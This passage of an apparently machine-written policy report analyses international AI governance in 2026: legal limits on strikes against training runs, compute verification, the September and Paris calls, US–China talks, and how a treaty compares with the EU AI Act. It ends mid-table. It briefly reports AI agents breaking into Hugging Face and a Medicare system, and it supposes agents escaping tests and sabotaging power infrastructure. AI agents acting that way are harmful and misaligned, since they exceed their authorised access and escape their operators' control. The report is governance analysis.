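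The MIRI draft's "protective actions" fit these rules badly. Many governments accept self-defence against an attack that is about to happen, but a training run is not an armed attack, and its danger may be months away or uncertain. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, claiming self-defence, the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike. Supporters could argue that superintelligence is a new kind of danger that leaves no time to respond later, but they would be asking for a change in the law.

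Members of an AI treaty might try to solve this by consenting in advance to strikes. The African Union's founding treaty gives the Union a right to intervene in a member state in cases such as genocide. Lawyers disagree about whether the Union could intervene without the Security Council's approval, and the UN Charter overrides any conflicting treaty. A government could also probably withdraw its consent before a strike.

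The ban on threats causes a further problem. The International Court of Justice concluded in 1996 that a threat to use force is illegal if the force itself would be illegal. The drafters want an explicit threat to deter violations, but under that rule the threat could be unlawful before anyone acted on it.

The law on cyberattacks is less clear. Many governments treat a cyberattack as a use of force if it does damage comparable to that of a physical attack. A milder operation that temporarily disabled a state's chips might count as a countermeasure, but only if that state had actually broken the treaty.

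Different rules apply once a war has begun. *Data Centers as Military Objectives* (Milanovic and Schmitt, 2026) examines legal questions raised by Russian and Ukrainian attacks on data centres. In general, an army may attack a building only if the building contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. Many data centres also serve hospitals and banks, so commanders must weigh the expected harm to civilians.

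### Whether present tools are good enough

Researchers disagree more about how much doubt governments can accept than about the methods for checking compliance. Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions and still finds that checking compliance with rules on data centres appears possible within a few years, if governments make a serious effort. Scher and Thiergart are also hopeful, because inspectors with physical access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet.

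Ansari is more worried about timing. The methods a treaty most needs are the least developed, and they may not be ready until more countries have learned to make advanced chips.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) examines a limited agreement under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a set size and allow monitoring. Such a deal would reduce surprises without stopping development. But Daley argues that better monitoring exposes more secrets, while restricting it leaves doubts that domestic opponents can use to demand more access. In the 1963 dispute over nuclear inspections, the governments, not technical experts, set the number of inspections each side proposed, based on how much uncertainty they could accept. AI negotiators would have to make the same judgment.

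In November, Shih, Song and colleagues, a group that includes American and Chinese researchers, set out three complementary approaches to verification in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026). The approaches are based on oversight, technical proofs and infrastructure. The researchers think practical arrangements need more research and testing. Their cooperation is encouraging, but it doesn't commit either government.

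The answer depends heavily on the compute threshold. Suppose a country hides 10,000 H100s, about the size at which satellite detection becomes unreliable, and each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. The right-hand column shows how long the same chips would need to train an equally capable model if training became three times more efficient each year for four years.

| Training limit | Time to reach it today | Time to match that ability in four years |
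|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 3 days | 51 minutes |
| 10^25 FLOP | 29 days | 9 hours |
| 10^27 FLOP | 8 years | 36 days |

Current tools look good enough to verify an agreement to declare training runs of around 10^27 FLOP, provided that inspectors can enter the known sites, but they can't reliably enforce a ban at 10^24 FLOP. Even the agreement on declarations would become much harder to police within a few years unless governments found better ways to locate hidden chips.

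Distributed computing, which spreads one training run across several sites, would weaken satellite monitoring sooner. By April 2026, start-ups had trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, according to Ansari. Training a model of that size on a trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is less than a hundredth of the AI Act's threshold and far below the frontier. But if distributed training became as efficient as training in one place, the size of each building would matter much less, and inspectors would have to account for nearly every chip.

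Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if officials track every new chip from the factory, they need to search for hidden ones only when a country joins the treaty. Each year without a registry adds chips to that search, which is a strong reason to start registering them early. The United States could begin before any treaty exists by checking the chips it exports, and Avellar and Grunewald suggest using those checks to test methods for a later agreement.

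## Which governments have agreed to what

Inspectors can check only the countries that let them in, so a treaty's value depends heavily on who joins. By early December 2026, about two dozen governments had signed statements calling for tighter control of frontier AI. None of these is a treaty, and neither the United States nor China signed the main ones. The two have preferred to deal with each other directly and have published few details of what they agreed.

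### The summits from 2023 to 2026

At the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". In Seoul the following May, 16 companies promised to set limits on the risks they would accept. About 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI at the Paris summit in February 2025, but the United States and Britain refused. The US vice-president, J. D. Vance, warned that too much regulation could kill the industry, while the British government complained that the text was vague about global governance and neglected national security. In February 2026, the United States and China both signed the Delhi summit's declaration, which contained only voluntary commitments.

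### The September call for control

On 21 September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched an appeal to keep the most capable models under human control. The text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), is less than a page long and makes three requests:

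- Companies should adopt transparent safety procedures, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing", and give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise.
- UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when models cross capability thresholds.

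The leaders asked companies for mandatory tests, but only a government can make a test mandatory, and none of the leaders promised to pass such a law. Their request to UN members comes closest to a charter, although they asked members only to explore an institution, which is far short of negotiating one. They also didn't specify the capability thresholds, which negotiators would probably find harder to agree on than the institution itself.

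Leaders or ministers from 20 countries signed at the launch, including Germany, Spain, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. The launch list has 22 leaders because it includes von der Leyen and both Finland's president and its prime minister. The summary above *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) mistakenly gives 22 as the number of countries. Stanciuc counted 21 countries the day after the launch, when the Dutch government published the text.

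The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan, India and South Korea had not signed at the launch. France's absence stood out because many of its neighbours had signed, but Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* sensibly cautions that a missing signature doesn't prove opposition. Seven weeks later, French president Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting whose declaration named the September call as part of the groundwork.

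### The Paris Call

Macron's meeting on 9 November produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, the most detailed of the texts from late 2026. About 50 people joined by video, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic.

Official lists of the Paris Call's signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, and says the list is still growing. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits the Japanese company Sakana AI. Going by the longer list, only five governments signed both the September call and the Paris Call. Germany and the European Commission signed only the September call.

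The Dutch version and Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include verification among the urgent priorities, but the Canadian version does not. The difference has little practical effect, because no version sets up a verification system.

#### What the signatories promised

All the signatories agreed to build a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks. They would publish non-sensitive results in a standard format so that researchers in different countries could compare them. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. They also recognised that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including cross-border damage.

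Developers promised to disclose their models' abilities, limitations and known risks. They also promised to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", wording that makes it easy for a company to refuse. They acknowledged the danger of abliteration, a technique that edits a model's internal workings so that it is less likely to refuse harmful requests. Anyone who has downloaded a model can try this, but the companies did not promise to stop releasing models for download.

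The companies' most useful promise is to have a way of shutting down their models, including during training and internal use, where the AI Act is weakest. But the promise covers only operations within the company's control, so it would help with an agent that misbehaves on the company's own servers but much less with one that has copied itself elsewhere.

The signatories also commit to "ensure strict compliance with rigorous safety standards", but only those that national authorities have set or recognised. This adds no obligation in the EU, where a law already requires them to comply, or in countries that have not set or recognised any such standards.

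The signatories recognised the value of sharing timely information about serious cyberattacks and losses of control. They did not agree to a deadline for reports or say who should receive them. They will explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

The French group CeSIA complained that the Paris Call is too weak, and *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that it contains no shared limits on risk. Both criticisms are fair. In Seoul in 2024, companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set themselves. The Paris Call cites those commitments but contains no similar promise.

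The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. But Google and Meta had signed the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments, in September.

### Bridgetown and the one-year request

Barbados hosted a Special Summit on AI Safety that closed in Bridgetown on 23 November. Its Call to Action urges governments, companies, banks and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. According to Xinhua, participants also proposed regional pools of chips that would give every country a basic amount of computing power, and urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control.

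A shared pool of chips would be useful for safety as well as for business, because a government without chips has to trust other people's tests. A region could afford 1,000 H100s, which would cost about $31 million at the 2025 price of about $31,000 each. That would be enough to test or adapt existing models. Training a new model to the AI Act's threshold on them would take more than nine months, so these pools would not create many new frontier developers for inspectors to monitor.

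At the end of the summit, António Guterres asked UN members to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with credible and independent oversight. He also wanted countries to be more open about near misses, which the AI Act's reporting rules largely leave out. The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to evaluate and verify their risks. He added that the countries with the greatest AI capabilities have the greatest responsibility, Xinhua reports.

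Guterres can ask for a framework but cannot make governments negotiate one, and his term ends on 31 December 2026. Two new UN bodies could do some of the preparation, though neither has the power to adopt a treaty. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned in September that current safeguards were "unravelling". The other body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is open to every member state.

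### The Dumfries House Principles

On 4 December the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that organises discussions on international affairs, published ten principles for AI. They originated in a private meeting in September at Dumfries House in Scotland, where King Charles III urged AI leaders to keep the technology under human control. Ditchley then developed the text in confidential talks, according to *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026).

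The principles require that AI be safe, honest and transparent by design, and that people always control it. They describe caution at the frontier as common sense. They also cover the environment, education and fulfilling work. ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) quotes their mention of "potential existential risks".

LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories. Constantin reports more cautiously that people from these companies and Amazon worked on the principles. The difference matters little in practice, because Ditchley stated that the principles were not meant to set out a system of regulation, and a company could accept all ten without changing how it tests a model.

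### The texts compared

| Text | Who backs it | Legally binding | Limit on AI | Testing | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, 21 September | Leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission at launch | No | None; mentions thresholds without setting them | Asks for mandatory tests before release | None |
| Paris Call, 9 November | Six to nine governments, nine or ten companies and several research groups | No | None | Outside tests where "appropriate" | None |
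| Bridgetown Call to Action, 23 November | Participants in the Barbados summit | No | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Guterres's request, 23 November | The UN Secretary-General | No | None | Asks for independent evaluation | A framework by November 2027 |
| Dumfries House Principles, 4 December | The Ditchley Foundation and people from AI companies, government, universities and charities | No | None | None | None |

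When the Global Call for AI Red Lines began, Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* warned that supporters would struggle to turn the call into action. Less than a month before the campaign's deadline, no government had signed a text that forbids any AI capability.

### The American position

During the UN General Assembly in September, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. His adviser Michael Kratsios had taken the same position in Delhi in February. The administration also avoids compulsory approval at home. In June, Trump ordered agencies to design a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release.

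The administration has been more willing to make bilateral deals with China. In May, Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026). After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

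Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

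International law can sometimes hold a state to a spoken promise, but other states would first have to prove what it promised. The word "involved" could mean that an officer chooses every target or that someone approves a list of hundreds in a few minutes. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi had made a narrower commitment that humans would control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House put that commitment in writing.

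Washington has a practical reason to prefer these bilateral talks. The United States leads in frontier AI, so it has the most to lose from common limits. In a global body it would have to bargain with many countries that have no frontier developers, while with China it can trade one restriction for another.

### The Chinese position

China's government has been more supportive of global rules, at least in its public statements. In 2025 it signed the Paris statement that the United States refused to sign. That July it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai, and it generally wants the UN to play the leading role. In its account of the Shenzhen talks, it said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

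Chinese officials also seem to take catastrophic risk more seriously than they once did. In November, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, could threaten human survival.

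But China did not sign the September call or the Paris Call, although the language on human control in both is close to its own. A government also risks little by supporting global governance while its main rival is blocking it. China's support for global governance would be tested only if it had to accept a specific limit, or foreign inspectors in a Chinese data centre.

The incident channel may prove to be the most useful result of the year's talks. If an American AI agent escaped from a test and broke into the network of a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing might reasonably suspect an attack. A quick message with the developer's technical records could persuade them that it was an accident and help them remove the agent. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 to avoid similar misunderstandings, and it was valuable even though it didn't limit any weapons.

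### Britain's plan for the G20

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, in January 2027. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that he wanted to use the presidency to reach a global agreement on AI, which leaders would approve at a summit in Manchester in November 2027. He said that "humans have to remain in control of this technology". Guterres's deadline falls in the same month as the summit, so the two efforts could support each other.

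The G20's main advantage is that its members include both the United States and China, as well as the EU, India, Japan and South Korea. Britain, which has one of the most experienced public AI testing institutes, has been looking for partners. On 12 November it agreed to work more closely with Norway on AI, including on international governance, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

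ABC News reports that Burnham wants leaders to "ratify" the agreement in Manchester, but they could not ratify a treaty there in the legal sense. G20 leaders normally issue political declarations by consensus. If they agreed to start negotiating a treaty, and the talks took as long as those on the pandemic treaty, governments would adopt a text in about April 2031 and could then begin ratifying it.

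Consensus also gives each member considerable power to weaken the text. The others can go ahead without a member that refuses, as they did in Johannesburg in 2025 when the United States stayed away. But a Manchester declaration without the United States would have much the same weakness as the Paris Call.

Burnham's record makes it hard to predict what he will propose. His government rejected a ban on superintelligence. Britain did not help launch the September call, but it later signed the Paris Call, according to the Dutch list. A modest agreement on testing and incident reports would fit that record best.

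### Would a crisis bring agreement?

In March 2026, before the summer's break-ins, Chatham House suggested that rapid progress might need a crisis. Good historical evidence supports this view. The United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Cuba in October 1962, and by the following August they had agreed on the hotline and signed the partial test ban. Governments adopted the convention on reporting nuclear accidents five months after Chernobyl.

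The events of 2026 fit a weaker form of the forecast. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and by November governments had issued two declarations and heard from AI executives in the Security Council. These responses came quickly but set no limits. Someone who believes the forecast can reply that the break-in did too little damage to count as a crisis. That may be right, but it makes the forecast hard to disprove, because any incident that doesn't lead to a treaty can be called too small.

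A bigger disaster might not lead to an agreement either. Covid killed millions, yet the United States and China blamed each other, and the United States withdrew from the pandemic treaty negotiations before they ended. An AI disaster could divide governments in the same way if each suspected the other of causing it. Leaders are more likely to cooperate when they agree on what happened, as they did after Chernobyl. Independent investigators and shared incident reports would therefore be valuable before a crisis, even if no treaty were likely soon.

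Someone who accepts the forecast still has a good reason to draft a treaty early, as governments did with the ozone layer.

### Is fear of the worst risks enough?

The article that the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) published in July offers a more hopeful forecast. It draws on a report by the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, which argues that governments with very different political systems are converging on the same four dangers:

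- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or nuclear command systems
- biological and chemical weapons
- manipulation of people on a huge scale
- highly autonomous systems that their operators cannot control

According to GCSP, rules for the most powerful AI models are converging. Thresholds of around 10^26 FLOP have been used or considered in South Korea, by a Chinese standards committee and in an American draft bill. The Strategic Foresight Group proposes an international threshold between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP, which officials would combine with evidence of unusually dangerous abilities. Governments would then test these models before release and require companies to report critical incidents within about 72 hours.

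This evidence is encouraging but mixed. Some of the examples are laws, while others are drafts, voluntary standards or the policies of a single company or laboratory. The proposed threshold is 10 to 100 times higher than the AI Act's, so the EU would have to either keep its own stricter rule or stop automatically covering some models it covers today. The article also presents the four risks as undisputed, then concedes that loss of control, the risk the strictest treaties are meant to address, is the most debated.

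Governments can fear the same outcome and still refuse to limit themselves. Bessent's protocol would keep advanced models away from terrorists without requiring the United States or China to slow down. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted it together in the 1960s because both feared the spread of nuclear weapons, even as they were building thousands of their own.

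AI could plausibly follow the same pattern. The United States and China could agree fairly soon on security against theft, screening of DNA orders and warnings about incidents. They would limit their own most capable models only if they feared losing control much more or had much better ways to detect cheating.

The article's best argument is that states usually begin with narrow, practical measures and build larger institutions later. The September dialogue and incident channel fit that pattern, so their small size is weak evidence against a treaty in ten years, although it is strong evidence against one in 2027.

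### Will rivalry prevent a treaty?

Pessimists expect each government to keep racing because it fears what the other would do with a lead. Guterres told the Security Council that commercial interests and geopolitical rivalry had already set off an "uncontrolled race". The American refusals in Paris in 2025 and 2026 and Trump's rejection of any international scheme fit this forecast.

Even a US president who wanted an AI treaty would need the Senate's consent. The Senate last approved a major nuclear arms treaty in 2010, and that treaty, New START, expired in February 2026.

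A rough calculation shows why the American decision matters so much. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the United States accepts a binding limit by the end of 2028, and a 70% chance that China joins if it does. The chance that both join is then 0.2 × 0.7, or 14%. If China were certain to follow, this would rise only to 20%, while doubling the American chance would raise it to 28%. These numbers are guesses, and they would change if China is less willing than its statements suggest.

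Rivalry is the best explanation for what happened in 2026, and it makes a binding limit on frontier training very unlikely in the next year or two. But it doesn't rule out every agreement. American and Soviet leaders signed arms treaties when their countries were at least as hostile as the United States and China are now, and Trump sees a need for joint guardrails. American domestic politics could also prove the forecast wrong, since lawmakers have introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and even the companies are asking for binding rules.

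### What an agreement without the two powers could do

An agreement that left out the United States and China would cover little of the world's frontier AI development. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that all other countries together had only about a tenth of the world's AI supercomputer performance. Most of them were not about to build superintelligence, so a promise not to build it would change little.

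They would have more influence as customers. Aguirre wants every country to license AI developers, make executives criminally liable for serious harm and exclude companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements. He also wants a halt to the most dangerous work, especially on AI that improves itself. A country can do most of this without American or Chinese consent, but it can halt research only in its own territory.

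Exclusion from the market would be a much stronger threat if member countries acted together. The developer in the earlier example earned €2 billion a year in the EU and would have left rather than accept a pause that cost it €5 billion worldwide. If it also earned €4 billion a year in other member countries, exclusion from all of them would cost it €6 billion a year.

| Who would exclude the developer | Profit at risk in a year | Cheaper choice for the developer |
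|---|---|---|
| The EU alone | €2 billion | Leave the market |
| All members | €6 billion | Accept the pause |
| All members except one worth €2 billion | €4 billion | Leave the market |

The last row is a good argument for a binding agreement. Each member would be tempted to keep using the developer's models while the others applied the pressure, and one important defection could make the threat fail. Unlike the Paris Call, a treaty would make defection a breach of law and could attach a penalty, though members could still defect.

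Members could also control some of the equipment that frontier developers need. The Netherlands signed both the September call and the Paris Call, and Japan signed the Paris Call. Companies in these two countries and the United States make most of the machines for producing advanced chips. Refusing to sell the machines to chipmakers that supply an unsafe developer would be a powerful threat. It would also be risky, because the Dutch company ASML depends on American components, and the United States and China could both retaliate against the Netherlands.

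Cooperation on incidents would be easier, and OpenAI's late notice to Australia about the Medicare break-in shows the need for it. Members could set up a single contact point, warn each other immediately, and require any company that sells to them to report incidents within 72 hours. They could also share the cost of testing models, which would help countries that cannot afford their own institute. The United States would not have to sign, because the reporting duty would apply to companies that do business in the members' territory.

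The treaty banning anti-personnel landmines is a useful precedent. The United States, China and Russia never joined it, but more than 160 countries did, and legal trade in the weapons almost disappeared. But in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced that they would leave because they feared Russia. Members of an AI agreement might also leave if American or Chinese AI gave a country outside it a frightening military advantage.

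Drafters could limit that danger by starting with duties that members would want to keep whatever non-members did, such as security checks and incident reports. They could include stricter limits in the same treaty that would take effect only once both the United States and China had ratified it. The two countries could then join a finished text, but other governments would first have to negotiate its hardest clauses without knowing what either would accept.

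## How a treaty and national rules compare

A treaty on AI binds governments, which must then regulate companies, while an EU law can bind companies directly. Europe is a good place to compare the two because the EU has passed the AI Act and has also ratified the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, the first binding international treaty on AI. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation separate from the EU. Its 46 member countries include all 27 EU countries.

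### What the convention requires

The convention aims to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Each member must:

- protect dignity, privacy and equality when people develop and use AI, and protect courts, elections and public debate from its misuse
- require transparency and oversight suited to the risks
- make someone accountable for harm, and give people an effective remedy if AI violates their human rights
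- assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, with tests before first use "where appropriate"
- appoint an independent body to check compliance
- consider whether some uses of AI need a ban or a moratorium

These duties leave most choices to each government. A member could consider banning a use of AI, decide against it and still comply. The convention has no compute threshold, no deadline for reporting incidents and no mention of catastrophic risk. The duty to reduce risks could cover a model that helped someone spread a deadly virus, because such a model would threaten the right to life, but the convention contains no instructions for governments on such a model.

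The duties apply in full only to public authorities and companies acting for them. A member must also address the risks from other companies, either by applying the convention's principles to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". According to the Dutch Treaty Database, the EU and Norway have chosen to apply the principles and Ukraine has chosen other measures. If the United States ratified the convention, it could argue that voluntary commitments such as the White House Accord were appropriate measures.

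The exemptions are also wide. Members don't have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, although these must still respect international law. The convention does not cover national defence. It also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless developers test them in a way that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

The convention's wording on tests is arguably better than the AI Act's, which may leave out accidental escapes. The convention's criterion is whether a test could harm people's rights. However, the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) requires the EU to carry out the convention "exclusively" through the AI Act and other EU law, so the convention's wording gives European regulators no new power.

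### Why the convention is not in force

By late October 2026, 20 states and the EU had signed the convention, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. China did not take part in the drafting, so it can join only after the convention takes effect and all the members agree to invite it.

The convention needs ratification by five signatories, at least three of them Council of Europe countries. The EU counts toward the five but not the three. France, Germany and the other EU countries can't count toward the three either, because the EU joined on behalf of them all. The three must therefore come from the 15 other Council of Europe countries that have signed, such as Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and Britain.

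The convention takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. If four suitable countries ratified it on 15 December 2026, it would take effect on 1 April 2027.

### How the two differ in practice

| | AI Act | Council of Europe convention |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Companies and public bodies that sell or use AI in the EU, wherever they are based | Governments that ratify it, and the EU |
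| Time to write | 39 months from proposal to entry into force | 21 months of negotiation |
| Status in December 2026 | In force, with some duties postponed | Not in force |
| How to change it | Majority votes in the Parliament and the Council | Every member must accept the change |
| How to leave | Leave the EU | Give three months' notice |
| Penalties | Fines, and removal of a model from the market | None |
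| Military uses | Not covered | Not covered |

#### Speed and amendment

Negotiators wrote the convention in little more than half the time the EU spent on the AI Act. They finished in March 2024, but governments have since had to sign and ratify it, which EU regulations do not require. The AI Act was not especially quick either, as more than five years passed between the Commission's proposal and its first power to fine the developers of the most capable models.

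The difference is larger when lawmakers want to change something. The Digital Omnibus, which National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) calls the AI Act's first substantive amendment, took about eight months from proposal to entry into force. An amendment to the convention needs the approval of the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers and then the acceptance of every member. If there were 20 members and each had a 95% chance of accepting within two years, the chance that all of them would accept is:

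0.95^20 ≈ 36%

Members can work around the unanimity requirement by adding separate agreements on particular subjects, and any member can protect people more strictly than the convention requires. The requirement is therefore mainly an obstacle to changing the rules for everyone.

Being easy to amend also makes a law easier to weaken, so someone who wants lasting limits on AI may prefer a treaty. But the convention does little to make limits last, because a member could leave it in three to four months, less than half the time the EU needed to pass the Omnibus.

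#### Penalties

No court or official can fine a government for breaking the convention. Members must report on their work within two years of joining and regularly after that. They settle disputes by negotiation, and their joint meeting, the Conference of the Parties, can make recommendations. Reports and recommendations may embarrass a government that cares about its reputation on human rights, but they wouldn't deter one that expected a military advantage from AI.

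The Commission's powers over AI developers are much stronger, though the AI Act's wording is polite. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, officials can "request" that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists failure to comply with such a request as grounds for a fine.

#### Military and security uses

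The AI Act doesn't apply to systems used *exclusively* for military, defence or national security purposes, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*. If a company sells similar systems to an army and to banks, the Act still covers the ones the banks use. Policing is harder to classify. National security is difficult to separate from public security, according to an article on Verfassungsblog, an academic forum on constitutional law. A tool for tracking suspected terrorists could arguably fall under either.

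The EU can't close this gap alone, because its founding treaties leave national security to the member states. The Council of the European Union asked the Commission not to discuss the subject at the convention's meetings. States that negotiate a treaty themselves face no such limit, so a treaty could restrict military models in several countries at once, as the drafts by Scher and colleagues and by Scholefield and colleagues would. National laws could do the same one country at a time, but rivalry between countries makes that unlikely.

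#### Democratic control

Members of the European Parliament could rewrite individual clauses of the AI Act, but they had to accept or reject the convention as a whole. They accepted it by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). National parliaments in the EU had no vote on ratification, since only the EU was joining.

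Elected representatives will also have less influence over how the convention develops. Its members will interpret it at their meetings, where the Commission will speak for the EU and the Council will help form the EU's positions.

The EU's voting power there is undecided. It wants 27 votes, one for each of its countries. If all 21 signatories joined, the EU would hold 57% of the votes with 27 and less than 5% with one. The members must agree on their voting rules by consensus, and the other members may not want to give the EU a permanent majority. If they refuse, the Council wants the Commission to propose that EU countries join individually alongside the EU.

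### Certifying countries instead of companies

Some designs combine the two levels by having national regulators supervise companies while an international body checks the regulators. The most detailed is jurisdictional certification, which Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed for all AI outside the armed forces and intelligence services. It would work in four steps:

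1. A new International AI Organization sets minimum standards, in consultation with national regulators and companies.
2. Each country writes the standards into its own law and enforces them.
3. The organisation certifies countries whose laws and enforcement are good enough.
4. Certified countries refuse to import products that depend on AI from uncertified countries, and they may also refuse to sell those countries AI chips.

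#### Models from aviation, shipping and finance

Civil aviation already works in a similar way. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well each country supervises its airlines, and it publishes the results. It can't ground an aircraft, but governments use its standards to decide which foreign airlines to admit. The US Federal Aviation Administration makes its own assessments. When it downgraded Mexico in 2021, Mexican airlines could not add flights to the United States until the country regained its rating in 2023.

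Shipping has a comparable system, in which ports can detain or turn away ships from countries that break international standards. In finance, the Financial Action Task Force publishes lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering. Its inspectors check whether a country's laws exist and whether they work in practice, which would be just as important for AI.

Trager and colleagues suggest standards under which developers would need a licence to train or release a model above a threshold such as 10^24 FLOP. Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would also need licences, and they could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers. Scher and colleagues would ban training at 10^24 FLOP, the level where Trager and colleagues would start licensing it, although the latter's figure was an example from 2023.

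#### Why countries might join

Governments would check their own leading AI companies, so foreign inspectors would not need to enter them. This would protect commercial secrets better than inspections modelled on those for nuclear power. A small country that could not afford a regulator could ask the international organisation to monitor its companies.

Trager and colleagues also address a common weakness of sanctions, which is that every government would rather let others bear the cost. They would make enforcing the trade restrictions a condition of certification, so a country that kept buying AI products from an uncertified supplier could lose its own certificate. Their report cites a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and co-authors, which found that treaties enforced through trade or finance were the most likely to work.

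The system could also start without a treaty. A group of countries could found an independent organisation and pass matching trade laws, then admit others.

#### Where certification could fail

Border officials can see which country an aircraft comes from, but they can't tell by looking at a car whether its designers used uncertified AI. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that controlling software is harder and that export rules would have to change. Importers would probably need to ask their suppliers, who might not know either.

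The United States is an even larger problem. Washington could pressure Mexico because Mexican airlines depend on American passengers. But if the international organisation refused to certify the United States, members would have to give up American AI or ignore their own rule. Trager and colleagues warn that if one important market left, others could follow. They hoped governments could agree on the structure within six months of a global summit. Three years after the Bletchley summit, no such organisation exists.

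Europe's data protection law is a more encouraging precedent. Under the GDPR, the Commission decides which foreign countries protect personal data well enough for companies to send it there freely. The EU's highest court struck down one arrangement for the United States in 2015 and its replacement in 2020. In 2022 President Biden gave Europeans new ways to challenge American surveillance, and the Commission approved a new arrangement the next year. Europe persuaded the United States to change some of its rules without a treaty. However, companies could keep sending data under special contracts in the meantime, so the EU never had to cut off American services completely.

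### One incident under three sets of rules

In a hypothetical case, an American developer sells a model in Europe, and a Portuguese company uses it as an agent to maintain software. The agent gets into a regional power company's control system and destroys equipment that will take months to replace. The developer is also running a newer version with the same flaw internally in California.

Under the AI Act, the developer must report to the AI Office without undue delay and, where appropriate, to national authorities. If it signed the Code of Practice, it must report within two days of learning that its model was involved. The European Commission would probably begin with informal talks, which its *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes as its preferred first step. It could then demand documents and have experts examine the model. If they found a serious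 systemic risk, the Commission could require safeguards or have the model withdrawn from the EU. The developer could offer its own fixes, and the Commission could make them legally binding.

The Commission would have much less influence over the newer version in California. It could ask about that version while investigating the model on sale, but its legal power over a model that has never reached the market is disputed.

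The convention would add almost nothing. Even if it were in force and the United States had ratified it, the developer would not have to report to any international body. The US government would have to share "relevant and useful information" with other members, but only "as appropriate". The members could discuss the incident and recommend improvements. People whose rights the incident violated should have a way to complain, but in Europe they would do so under existing laws.

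Under a charter based on jurisdictional certification, the developer would instead report to an American regulator, within 72 hours if the charter's standards set that deadline. The regulator would inform the international organisation, which would warn other countries. The regulator could stop both versions of the model. If it did nothing, the organisation could withdraw the United States' certificate.

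| | AI Act | Convention, if the United States joined | Charter with certification |
|---|---|---|---|
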